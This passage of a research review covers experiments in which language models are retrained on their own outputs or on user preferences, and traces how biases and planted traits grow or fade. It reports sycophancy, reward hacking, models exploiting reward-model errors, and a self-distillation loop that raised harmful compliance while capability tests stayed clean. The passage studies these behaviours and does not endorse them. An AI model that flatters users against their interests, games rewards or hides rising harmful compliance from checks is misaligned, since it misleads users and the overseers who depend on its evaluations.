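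The second requirement holds for some models and questions but not others. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, told models how many of 10 coin flips had come up heads and asked them to predict the number of heads in 100 flips. They then simulated 10 new flips at the predicted rate and repeated the question. Earlier researchers had found that such chains end at all heads or all tails, which seemed to mean that models expect completely biased coins. Cui and Yu point out that a model that just repeats the observed rate would also reach these extremes, through drift. To distinguish the two explanations, they varied the starting number of heads, which should eventually stop affecting the chain if the model is a sampling learner.

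All the models ran at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o-mini nearly always repeated the observed rate, and its chance of ending at all heads matched the starting share of heads. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each gave the same final distribution from every start, and for the two Claude models it centred on one half. When the question was about life expectancy, no model's final distribution depended on the starting point. A temperature of 1 therefore only prevents the sampler from altering a model's probabilities. A model that already gives one answer nearly all the probability will still behave almost deterministically.

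In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) later extended the tests from prompts to training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten rounds, starting each round from the original model. Each round used 50,000 passages of model-written text, sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which replaced the previous round's data. In the Llama runs, the share of regular verb forms rose from 62% to 87% in English and also rose in German and Turkish.

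Temperature alone could push a 62% majority even higher in ten rounds, but it cannot explain which verbs changed. By the third round, "wringed" was displacing "wrung", although "wrung" is the usual form in human text and sharpening should have protected it. The much more frequent "went" largely survived. This pattern suggests that the models are biased toward regular forms, and that this bias prevails where the data contain few examples of the irregular form.

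At least one property reversed direction, although Ren and colleagues' theorem would predict steady movement. A score for how consistently sentence structure reflected meaning rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third round, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 moved the peak from the fourth round to the second. When Guo and colleagues kept only the 70% of passages that did best on tests of comprehension and consistency, the score was still 0.48 after ten rounds. Keeping a random 70% left it at 0.33, about the same as with no filter.

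## Experiments that retrain language models on their own text

Several research groups have trained successive language models on text generated by a model with a measurable trait or bias, and tracked how the trait changed. Their results conflict. Roe and colleagues found that most traits persisted or faded, whereas biases grew within a few rounds in experiments with political news and professional biographies. The groups used different data, decoding methods and measures, and some carried model weights over between rounds.

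### Copying a planted trait

Roe and colleagues deliberately gave each series of models one of seven traits. "Bliss" is a mystical, effusive tone, "lucky" is superstitious optimism, and "NVIDIA bear" is pessimism about the chipmaker's shares. The other four are hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy and misalignment. They taught misalignment through examples of risky financial advice.

For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers first trained a chat model on a few examples of the trait to produce a *seed model*. The seed model answered requests for advice about work, health and everyday dilemmas, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on those answers alone. Each later cycle trained another fresh copy on the previous model's answers, so only text passed from one model to the next. The models were Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 4 and 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini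 scored their answers to 12 test questions on a scale from 1 to 100. The threshold for amplification was 15 points above the seed model's score, which was meant to exceed the noise in this scoring.

Amplification occurred only in isolated settings. The lucky score rose with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Qwen's hopelessness score reached 83 to 99 with 14, 16 or 20 seed examples, but returned to the original model's score of about 2 with neighbouring numbers of examples. Larger batches gave steadier results. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in a longer test it persisted for 20 cycles without growing.

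To find out how reliable the amplifying cases were, Roe and colleagues repeated them with new random seeds. In one set of repetitions they kept the original seed model, and in the other they retrained it as well. The table shows how many repetitions amplified.

| Trait | Same seed model | Retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, weights carried over | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
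| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA bear | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

None of the lucky repetitions amplified, so the contrast between 24 and 26 seed examples was probably due to chance in single runs. But two-thirds of the hopelessness repetitions amplified from the same seed models, which suggests that those models had a real upward tendency.

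Retrained seed models often did not acquire the trait at all, which left later cycles with nothing to amplify. This limits how much the near-total failure with those models counts against amplification. Small differences in training can have a large effect on whether a seed model acquires the trait. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the seed model's score from the 5% threshold to the 40% threshold, and two more examples took it past 80%. The rate of 43 in 170 is a better guide, but it comes from settings that had already amplified once, so the rate in settings chosen beforehand would presumably be lower.

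### Small batches and chance

Random drift may explain much of the amplification in the smallest batches. Suppose half of a model's answers show a trait, and each new model exactly reproduces the trait's share in 30 answers sampled from the previous model. After six cycles, sampling noise alone produces a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points in that share, and roughly a quarter of runs end at least 15 points higher than they started. With 1,000 answers per cycle, the standard deviation is about 4 points, and a rise of 15 points almost never happens.

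This calculation fits the finding that amplification appeared with 30 or 40 answers and disappeared with 250 or more. The comparison is rough because the trait score reflects how strongly answers express the trait as well as how many do. Roe and colleagues also did not test this explanation. Drift alone would produce about as many rises as falls, but falls were more common in their experiments, so copying probably loses some of the trait in each cycle.

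*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports related experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each. One baseline fine-tuned each model on labels it had generated, with no further selection. This weakened three of the four kinds of planted fault, including reward hacking (in which a model games the measure of its success), and left the fourth about the same.

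### Documents instead of conversations

Models are trained on web text as documents rather than as answers to questions, so Roe and colleagues repeated the experiment with free-form documents. They gave each model a neutral opening to continue, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the continuations. They used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion. The traits were bliss, misalignment and NVIDIA bear.

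Traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but persisted or faded with 50. These cases were somewhat less fragile than those in supervised fine-tuning, since some recurred with a different batch size or learning rate.

### Preference pairs and carried-over weights

The exception was training on preference pairs with DPO. The chosen answer always came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original model, without any person or model comparing them. This setup imitates users who consistently prefer newer outputs. Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on 100 seed pairs, then on 40 to 160 pairs per cycle that it generated at a temperature of 0.8.

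In the main version, each cycle continued training from the latest weights. The lucky trait grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per cycle, across five values of the penalty strength β. Bliss also rose strongly, misanthropy moderately, and misalignment hardly at all. The lucky trait still grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles earlier.

When each cycle restarted from the original weights, the lucky and misanthropy scores stayed close to the original model's. The main exception was with a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per cycle, where the lucky score rose slightly but stopped rising after the second cycle. Roe and colleagues conclude that amplification requires continual training.

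However, reliable growth required a preference for the model's own answers as well as carried-over weights. In supervised fine-tuning, carrying over the weights made little difference for hopelessness, and continual training of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own documents produced no amplification.

| Training signal | Restarted weights | Carried-over weights |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Mostly persistence or decay | Little different |
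| Preference for the latest model's answers | Little or no growth | Reliable amplification |

A likely reason is that each DPO cycle moves the model a small step away from the original model's answers. These steps add up when the weights carry over from one cycle to the next, while restarting from the original model keeps only the latest step.

Restarted models also receive less training than continued ones. A restarted model gets only one cycle, or 20 to 80 small updates, while a continued model gets that amount again in every cycle. The trait was also barely visible in the early cycles, so restarted models may never have acquired enough of it to amplify. Roe and colleagues also tried higher learning rates, but these made most restarted models incoherent, so those runs can't rule out this explanation.

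The reference model also differed between the two setups. Runs that carried weights over penalized distance from the latest model, so the total distance from the original could keep growing, while runs that restarted the weights penalized distance from the original. The experiments do not show whether a fixed reference would stop the growth even if training continued from the latest weights.

A more recent experiment found strong amplification in training that carried weights over from one step to the next and used no preference pairs. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models to reproduce the predictions they would make with an extra cue in the prompt. Each updated model then became the teacher for the next step. The experiment used the harmless cue "Excellent" and 20 harmful requests that the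 original models had refused or answered safely.

On a separate set of 440 unsafe requests, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. These are averages over three random seeds, measured at the point in training where harmful behaviour on two benchmarks was strongest. A cue that told the model not to help did not cause a rise. The cue that did may act like the preference rule in DPO, because it pushes every update in a similar direction. Since the first answers were safe, checking the initial training text for harmful content would have found no worrying skew.

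### Amplification and coherence

In the supervised and document experiments, strong amplification usually damaged the text. By the time the lucky score approached its maximum, the model was writing mostly strings of emojis. Hopeless models repeated apologies or echoed the question. Roe and colleagues see this damage as a natural safeguard, because a useless model is unlikely to spread a trait unnoticed.

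This protection is incomplete. Sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising users who had stopped taking their medication or wanted to replace surgery with essential oils. With DPO, coherence scores mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter by the fourth cycle.

Roe and colleagues also estimated how many plausible next tokens a model had to choose from. This number rose in the DPO runs where the lucky trait grew, so those models were not just repeating a few phrases. It later dropped sharply in the three runs that lost most of their coherence. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that performance on mathematics and instruction-following stayed intact, so ordinary quality tests would not have revealed the rise in harmful compliance.

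### Political slant in GPT-2

The older evidence for amplification comes from natural bias in a much smaller model. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then ran ten rounds of training on synthetic articles, replacing the data each round.

GPT-2 received the headline and then successive 64-token blocks of the original article to produce each synthetic article. It generated the next 64 tokens after each one, without random sampling. A classifier trained on human-written news labelled the political leaning of the synthetic articles.

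Before any fine-tuning, the classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning. Training on the balanced human articles raised this to 53.7%, and training on synthetic articles raised it to a peak of 67.6% in the sixth round. The centrist share stayed at about 35%, so the right-leaning share grew mainly because the left-leaning share shrank.

Deterministic decoding probably contributed to this growth. The classifier may also have misjudged the later text, since a classifier that performs well on ordinary news may not do so on repetitive text. By the tenth round, one sample article consisted largely of the words "the president" repeated, and the classifier still gave it a 58% probability of being right-leaning.

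Wang and colleagues tested three remedies. Overfitting, which Taori and Hashimoto had proposed, slowed the growth of the bias at first but failed in later rounds and made the text worse. Adding a random 10% of the human articles to each round worked better, and 41.9% of the articles in the tenth round leaned right. Keeping all earlier data gave a similar share, 42.7%. These last two methods also prevented the decline in text quality.

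A second experiment tested the 10% remedy with human articles that were all centrist. GPT-2 started with 1,518 centrist articles, and the share of centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2% even with human articles in every round. This moved the output further from a balanced reference but closer to the human training data, narrowing that gap from 27 points to 12. Outside data pull a model's output towards the mix they contain, so this experiment could not have shown whether balanced articles would have helped.

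### Growth of bias without collapse

Wang and colleagues conclude from these experiments that bias amplification is separate from model collapse. The centrist series supports this conclusion, since its text quality held up while one share kept rising.

Their analysis of GPT-2's neurons is less convincing. Across 66 fine-tuned versions, they compared changes in the weights of 9,216 neurons with changes in political bias and text quality. They found 3,243 neurons whose weight changes correlated with changes in bias and 1,033 whose weight changes correlated with changes in quality, with 389 in both groups. Two unrelated lists of those lengths would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap is consistent with separate processes, but also with many accidental correlations. At their 5% threshold, about 460 neurons would pass each test by chance on average.

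They also simulated a bias that grows without sampling noise. They weighted each sample by the previous model's probability density, which squares the density in every round, much as a temperature of 0.5 squares probabilities before rescaling them. The simulation confirms that exaggeration can enlarge a bias when samples are large, but it doesn't show that GPT-2's training exaggerates this way.

### Gender gaps in biographies

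Bias also grew in an experiment with random sampling and far more text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies. The biographies covered 28 professions equally and contained about 2 million tokens. The researchers then ran five rounds of training on synthetic biographies sampled at a temperature of 0.9.

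In one version, the model continued each human-written biography from its first 30 tokens, so it wrote about half of the text. In the other, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three human-written examples from the same profession.

Proskurina and colleagues measured bias by asking the model to choose between a person's actual profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, they calculated the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies. The table shows the root mean square of these differences in percentage points.

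| Synthetic text | Weights | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued openings | Carried over | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.9 | 19.4 |
| Continued openings | Restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Written from examples | Carried over | 13.2 | 16.4 | 15.6 | 13.5 |
| Written from examples | Restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 18.9 |

When the model kept training on the human biographies instead, the gap stayed between 11 and 13 points, so the synthetic text seems to have caused the increase. But much of the increase came in the first round, including more than 90% of it for continued openings with restarted weights. This is consistent with a one-time jump when model text replaces human text, which is different from a skew that compounds.

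Proskurina and colleagues argue that carrying weights over from one round to the next makes the effect stronger. Their results support this when the model continued openings, but the reverse happened when it wrote biographies from examples. With examples and carried-over weights, the gap peaked at 18.8 points in the second round and then almost returned to its starting value, while the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 72%.

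The average also depends heavily on a few professions. In the first series in the table, attorneys and nurses account for about two-thirds of the increase in the mean squared gap. With restarted weights, the gap for nurses was 27 points in the first round, 8 in the third, 49 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth. Proskurina and colleagues report one series for each condition, so small differences between conditions may be noise.

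They also argue that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. Their best evidence is the first round with restarted weights and continued openings, where the gap rose by more than 4 points while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not change. The series with carried-over weights supports this less clearly, because its MMLU score fell from 42 to 36 by the third round, before the largest rise in the gap. Repeated training on human biographies also lowered MMLU to 35 by the last round, so most of that loss did not require synthetic text. They also measured how often the model prefers a stereotypical sentence to a matched alternative, which did not rise steadily.

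### How the human data change the outcome

The same loop can reduce or enlarge a bias, depending on where it starts. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (Kovač, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 rounds of training with four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. In each round, the researchers picked one of the four models, started from its original weights and trained it on 4,000 posts from a growing pool. They then added new human posts and the model's own posts to the pool.

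One experiment used tweets by US senators and varied the proportion from the left and the right. Extreme slants weakened over the rounds of retraining. A moderate left-wing slant grew, and a moderate right-wing slant turned into a left-wing one.

A single response curve could produce all three outcomes. If its stable point is slightly left of neutral, extreme starting positions move inwards, a position between neutral and the stable point moves further left, and a position just right of neutral crosses to the left. A left-wing slant would then stop growing at the stable point. Kovač and colleagues found that neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones, and that the left-wing shift was clearer when they excluded neutral tweets. A language model rated political leaning, so where its ratings place neutral affects which shifts count as reversals.

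GPT-2 moved to the right in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, but these newer models moved slightly to the left. This difference would be expected if each model tends towards its own level. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, generated new instruction data from its earlier outputs over three rounds, and the gender bias approached about the same level regardless of where it had started.

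Kovač and colleagues divided posts from Twitter and Reddit and paragraphs from Wikipedia into 800 groups to learn which features of human data make a retraining loop degrade. They ran two series for each group, with synthetic text making up an eighth or a quarter of the data added. Quality and diversity fell more over the rounds for groups with more varied vocabulary, and less for groups with more varied meanings or better writing. Varied vocabulary was the most consistent predictor, significant in 11 of 18 regressions. These are correlations across existing groups, so changing a data set's vocabulary would not necessarily change the outcome.

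When models trained on text from all three platforms at once, the features of one platform's data rarely predicted changes in the text they generated for another. Only 3 of the 72 cross-platform effects were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. A developer might therefore find a growing skew in one kind of text and none in another, even from the same model.

### Which differences could explain the conflict

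The table compares the designs of the four main experiments.

| Experiment | Parameters | Texts per round | Weights | Decoding | Bias | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues | 1–70 billion | About 30–1,000 | Both methods | Temperature 0.8 in DPO | Planted | Model's score |
| Wang and colleagues | About 0.1 billion | 1,518 | Not clearly stated | Deterministic | Natural | Classifier |
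| Proskurina and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 27,752 | Both methods | Temperature 0.9 | Natural | Gap in accuracy |
| Kovač and colleagues | 1–2 billion | 4,000 | Restarted | Temperature 1.5, unlikely tokens removed | Natural | Model's score |

The most important difference is probably where the bias came from. The original model doesn't have a planted trait such as hopelessness, so every restart begins with weights that favour ordinary answers, and imperfect imitation lets the trait fade. A natural bias is already in those weights, and each restart brings it back. This would explain why planted traits often faded while GPT-2's slant grew. None of the four experiments tested this explanation by running planted and natural biases through the same pipeline, though the one using senators' tweets with varied starting slants came closest.

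Roe and colleagues tested batch size and found that with larger batches the bias persisted but did not grow. Chance is a poor explanation for the slant in GPT-2. With 1,518 randomly sampled articles per round, drift would typically move the share by about 3 percentage points in six rounds, but the share rose by 14.

The effect of carrying over weights varied with the training method. It was large in DPO, small in imitation of planted traits, and opposite in the two versions of the biography experiment. The DPO result therefore does not show that restarting will stop every kind of amplification.

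Decoding remains a plausible explanation for part of the GPT-2 result, since Wang and colleagues did not repeat their series with random sampling. Their decoding method draws no random numbers, so replayed random seeds, which caused the rapid loss of diversity that Liu and Han found, cannot have affected it. Results can also vary for other reasons. When Liu and Han ran the same loop with the same seed on two computer clusters, the fraction of unique four-word sequences after three rounds differed by up to 0.07.

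The results show no consistent pattern by model size. Roe and colleagues found fragile amplification of hopelessness and sycophancy in both their 4-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that harmful compliance increased more in larger models. The two natural-bias experiments that reported clear amplification used very small models, and neither varied model size.

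### From small experiments to full pretraining

All these experiments fine-tuned models already pretrained on enormous amounts of text. Even the 2 million tokens of biographies are less than a millionth of the 17 trillion on which Trinity Large trained. Restarting a fine-tuning loop returns the model to weights that the synthetic text has not affected. Pretraining a new model starts from random weights, so the model's tendencies have to come from the new data, including any text by earlier models. The decay of planted traits in restarted fine-tuning may therefore not occur in successive rounds of pretraining.

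Pretraining data also contain much more fresh human text than most of these loops did. Kovač and colleagues varied the proportion of human text in a collection of tweets. Quality and diversity hardly changed when a sixteenth of the new posts were synthetic, fell more at an eighth and a quarter, and levelled off at about half. The estimate that 24% of web pages contain AI-written or AI-edited text is within the range where they saw losses, but each of those pages may contain only a little such text, and the text comes from many different models.

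Kovač and colleagues also increased the number of models per round from 1 to 20, and the proportion of synthetic data had qualitatively the same effect. These models were still small and fine-tuned. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained successive language models from scratch on children's stories, but measured prediction error rather than the share of any particular trait.

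## Preference feedback and selection by users or judges

In experiments by Roe and colleagues, traits grew reliably only when training favoured the latest model's answers in every comparison. Human raters are less consistent, but even a preference that decides a few comparisons in a hundred pushes the favoured answer's share up every round, and over enough rounds it can turn a rare answer into the usual one.

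### How a slight preference compounds

Suppose a model gives answer A with probability x. It writes two independent answers to each question, a rater picks the better one, and only the winners go into the next training set. With probability x², both answers are A, so an A wins whatever the rater prefers. With probability 2x(1 − x), the pair is *mixed*, meaning that one answer is A and the other is B. If A wins a mixed pair with probability s, the share of A among the winners is

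f(x) = x² + 2x(1 − x)s = x + x(1 − x)(2s − 1).

When s is 0.5, the process is neutral copying. When s is higher, the curve is above the diagonal for every share between 0 and 1, so A's share rises each round and the only stable fixed point is 100% A. The slope at zero is 2s, so while A is rare, its share is multiplied by about 1.04 each round at s = 0.52 and by about 1.20 at s = 0.60. The table shows the share of A under replacement, without sampling noise.

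| Round | s = 0.52 | s = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 6% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 29% |
| 30 | 3.2% | 75% |
| 40 | 4.6% | 96% |

Starting from 1%, A reaches 50% after 117 rounds at s = 0.52 and after 25 at s = 0.60. The log-odds of A grow by roughly 2s − 1 per round and must rise by ln 99, or about 4.6, to reach 50%, which gives estimates of 115 and 23 rounds. Growth is slow at first because few pairs are mixed. It is fastest at 50%, where half of all pairs are mixed and each round adds 5 percentage points at s = 0.60.

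Under accumulation, the same preference has almost no visible effect. At s = 0.60, the pool would have to grow about ten-billion-fold for A to rise from 1% to 50%. Preference training that continues from the latest weights is closer to replacement, because each round shifts probabilities that earlier rounds have already shifted.

Chance can also make a rare answer common, but it does not systematically push any answer up or down. With 1,000 winners per round and neutral copying, an answer that starts at 1% has a 1% chance of eventually taking over, and otherwise disappears. If the answer is A, the favoured one, a standard formula from population genetics puts that chance at about 55% when s is 0.52 and 98% when s is 0.60. A can still die out by chance while it has few copies. Larger batches make this less likely without weakening the preference, so with 10,000 winners per round, A almost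 always takes over even at s = 0.52.

### Training on the outputs that users pick

Midjourney, an image generator, shows users four images for each prompt and lets them enlarge the ones they like. A public data set called JourneyDB contains only enlarged images, so a model trained on it learns from images that users chose. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when developers repeat this process. In their model, a user sees K outputs and picks one, with probabilities proportional to e^r, where r is a *reward* that measures how much users like an output. With two outputs and two possible answers, this is the recursion above. Selection is stronger when there are more candidates. If the reward gap gives s = 0.60, a rare preferred answer becomes 20% more common per round with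 two candidates, 33% with four, and nearly 50% with very many.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises every round by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (largest possible e^r).

The reward therefore keeps rising as long as the model's outputs differ in how much users like them. As the model concentrates on the best-liked outputs, the variance in reward falls to zero and the reward stops rising. The model then produces only the highest-reward outputs, in the same proportions relative to each other as at the start. For example, if users like two answers equally and prefer both to everything else, selection removes the other answers but doesn't change the ratio between those two.

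Mixing the same real data into every round prevents this collapse. The reward still ends up higher than in the real data, and the model's distance from them stays within a fixed limit. The proof of that limit requires the selected outputs to make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of candidates. That means less than half with two candidates and less than a quarter with four.

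In the two-answer recursion, A can become much more common when less of the data is real. Suppose s is 0.60 and A makes up 1% of the real data. If half of each round's data is real, A settles at 1.2%. With 20% real data, it settles at 4%, and with 10%, at 46%. This happens because selection multiplies a rare answer's share by 1.2 each round, and real data can offset this growth only if it makes up more than about 17% of each round's data.

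The same researchers tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, using a classifier in place of users. When the classifier rewarded images that looked like aeroplanes, the retrained model eventually produced only aeroplanes. In a second test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its own label, whichever class that was. The class shares still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Filtering for quality can thus skew a trait that the filter doesn't target. When two-thirds of the data in each round were real, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose.

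### Hostile and careless raters

Some raters may want a different outcome from most users. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. The change in genuine users' average reward then has two parts. Genuine users' choices contribute an amount proportional to the variance of their reward, which is never negative. Hostile raters' choices contribute an amount proportional to the covariance between the two groups' rewards, which is positive if the groups tend to like the same outputs and negative if they tend to like opposite ones. The average still rises towards the maximum if the covariance is positive, but the proof no longer guarantees any improvement if it is negative.

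In pairwise selection, only the average value of s matters. If genuine users choose A in 60% of mixed pairs and hostile raters always choose B, the average falls below one half once more than one rater in six is hostile. If genuine users choose A in only 52%, the threshold is one in 26. Careless raters who choose at random do less harm. If half the raters are careless, a 60% preference becomes 55%, and A takes about twice as long to spread.

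Wei and Zhang also show that the guarantee can fail even when developers add real data to every round. In the two-answer case, real data keep A from disappearing. But if hostile raters have pushed the average below one half, A settles at a lower share than in the real data.

### Raters who reward agreement

The raters in these models prefer the same answer whoever asked the question, but with *sycophancy* the preferred answer depends on what the user already believes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies prompts in which the user signals a false belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". A response can agree with the belief or correct it.

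Suppose a model agrees with probability p before preference training. Training with a penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results. The probability of agreement therefore changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing responses, m₀ is the average among corrections, and Z is the average among all responses. The factor p(1 − p) is the same as in the pairwise recursion. A model that almost always corrects a particular mistake will hardly change on it, even if the reward favours agreement.

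Whether training makes the model more or less sycophantic depends on the rewards, which are learned from human comparisons. Only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can show whether raters favour agreement. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. They prove that if the average of these log-odds is positive, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement, and light training to increase that reward makes the model more sycophantic. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit them exactly.

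Training can reduce sycophancy even when agreeing responses win most comparisons with corrections. Suppose agreeing responses win 55% of comparisons with nine out of ten corrections but only 10% of comparisons with the tenth, which is unusually good. They win 50.5% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so light training reduces sycophancy. Stronger training depends more on the highest-scoring responses, so a few sycophantic answers with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

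One study tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistaken belief over correcting it. The study added a mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged a first answer with "Are you sure?".

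The next step was to generate several new answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. This confirms that the reward gap predicts the direction of change, but the experiment covered only one round of selection and did not follow any model through repeated retraining.

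Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of each response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is β ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that number is negative. They prove that this penalty gives the model closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one. They did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy.

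The correction requires a program that can recognise agreement, which is hard to do when a response accepts a false premise without saying so. It also doesn't reduce existing sycophancy. If it were applied in every round of retraining, each new model would keep the previous model's rate of agreement on prompts where the reward favours agreement, so the skew would persist instead of growing.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Because of this second possibility, the researchers conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers. Nobody has tested this, but people do rate answers to their own questions when they use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

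### The GPT-4o rollback

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users as an extra reward signal, also shows how a preference for agreeable answers can pass a developer's checks. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which compares how different groups of users respond to different versions. It judges these tests by the same kind of clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, and the results suggested that users liked the update. Other test results were generally good too, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users.

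Two days after the release, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. Restoring the previous version then took about 24 hours.

The A/B test probably gave little protection because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. A model that has learned to please users will tend to do well when users judge it. OpenAI now treats problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, and has said it will add tests for sycophancy.

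The episode is weaker evidence about repeated feedback. It shows how users' preferences can change a model in one round, but not whether the change compounds, because it involved one update and the company's account mentions no later model trained on ratings of the sycophantic version.

### A habit that grew across several models

A less serious case lasted through several generations of models. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched and rose further with GPT-5.4. At the time, ChatGPT offered several optional personalities, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained two-thirds of all uses of the word, nearly 80 times as many per response as other responses.

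OpenAI traced the model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage its Nerdy personality. In 76% of the data sets the company examined, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same task. Although the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, mentions of goblins rose at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that personality. Some of the model's answers were then used as examples for supervised fine-tuning. The company later found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

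This is one of the few public accounts of a small preference growing across several deployed models. It does not show how much of the growth came from reused answers, because GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found and removed the reward that favoured goblins. An experiment could separate the two causes by training one model with the reward but no reused answers, and another with reused answers but no reward.

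### Penalties and the choice of reference model

The penalty for moving away from a reference model limits how far preference training can shift a model, but the limit holds over many rounds only if the reference stays the same. If response A's reward exceeds response B's by d, and the penalty has weight β, the best trade-off between reward and penalty raises the log-odds of A over B by d/β relative to the reference.

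If raters choose A in 52% of mixed pairs, the implied reward gap is ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. With β = 0.1, training raises the log-odds of A by 0.8, which increases A's share from 1% to 2.2%. Repeating the training with the same reference and the same raters leaves A's share at 2.2%. If the developer makes the latest model the new reference each time, the log-odds rise by another 0.8 per round, and A's share reaches 5% after two rounds, 20% after four and 55% after six.

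Ferbach and colleagues found the same effect when users choose among very many candidates. In that limit, t rounds of retraining on the winners give the same result as one round of RLHF with β = 1/t, so the effective penalty approaches zero as the rounds continue. The growth of traits in continued DPO, where the reference model also changed each cycle, is consistent with this calculation.

Starting again from the original model has another advantage. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the full RLHF process four times on a language model with 410 million parameters. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained a much smaller one on its judgements. The language model could exploit errors in the small reward model to earn high scores for answers that the large one rated poorly.

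Collecting new comparisons on the latest model's answers made the small reward model more accurate, especially when the researchers also kept all the earlier comparisons. Most of the gains came in the first three iterations. Restarting the language model from the same base each time was robust, but models that built on earlier versions often failed to recover after exploiting the reward early on.

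New comparisons corrected the reward model's errors in predicting what raters prefer, but they cannot correct the preferences themselves. Wolf and colleagues used the simulated raters both to label the data and to measure success. If those raters had favoured agreement, a more accurate reward model would have favoured it too, and the resulting sycophancy would have raised the final scores.

### When both answers share the feature

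Preference data contain less information about a feature as it becomes universal, because fewer pairs have one answer with the feature and one without. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) repeated RLHF with a model whose better answers also tended to have an unwanted feature. The judge preferred the better answers, and since preference labels don't record the reason for a choice, the reward model learned to favour the feature too. Each iteration started again from the initial language model and added new comparisons to the earlier ones.

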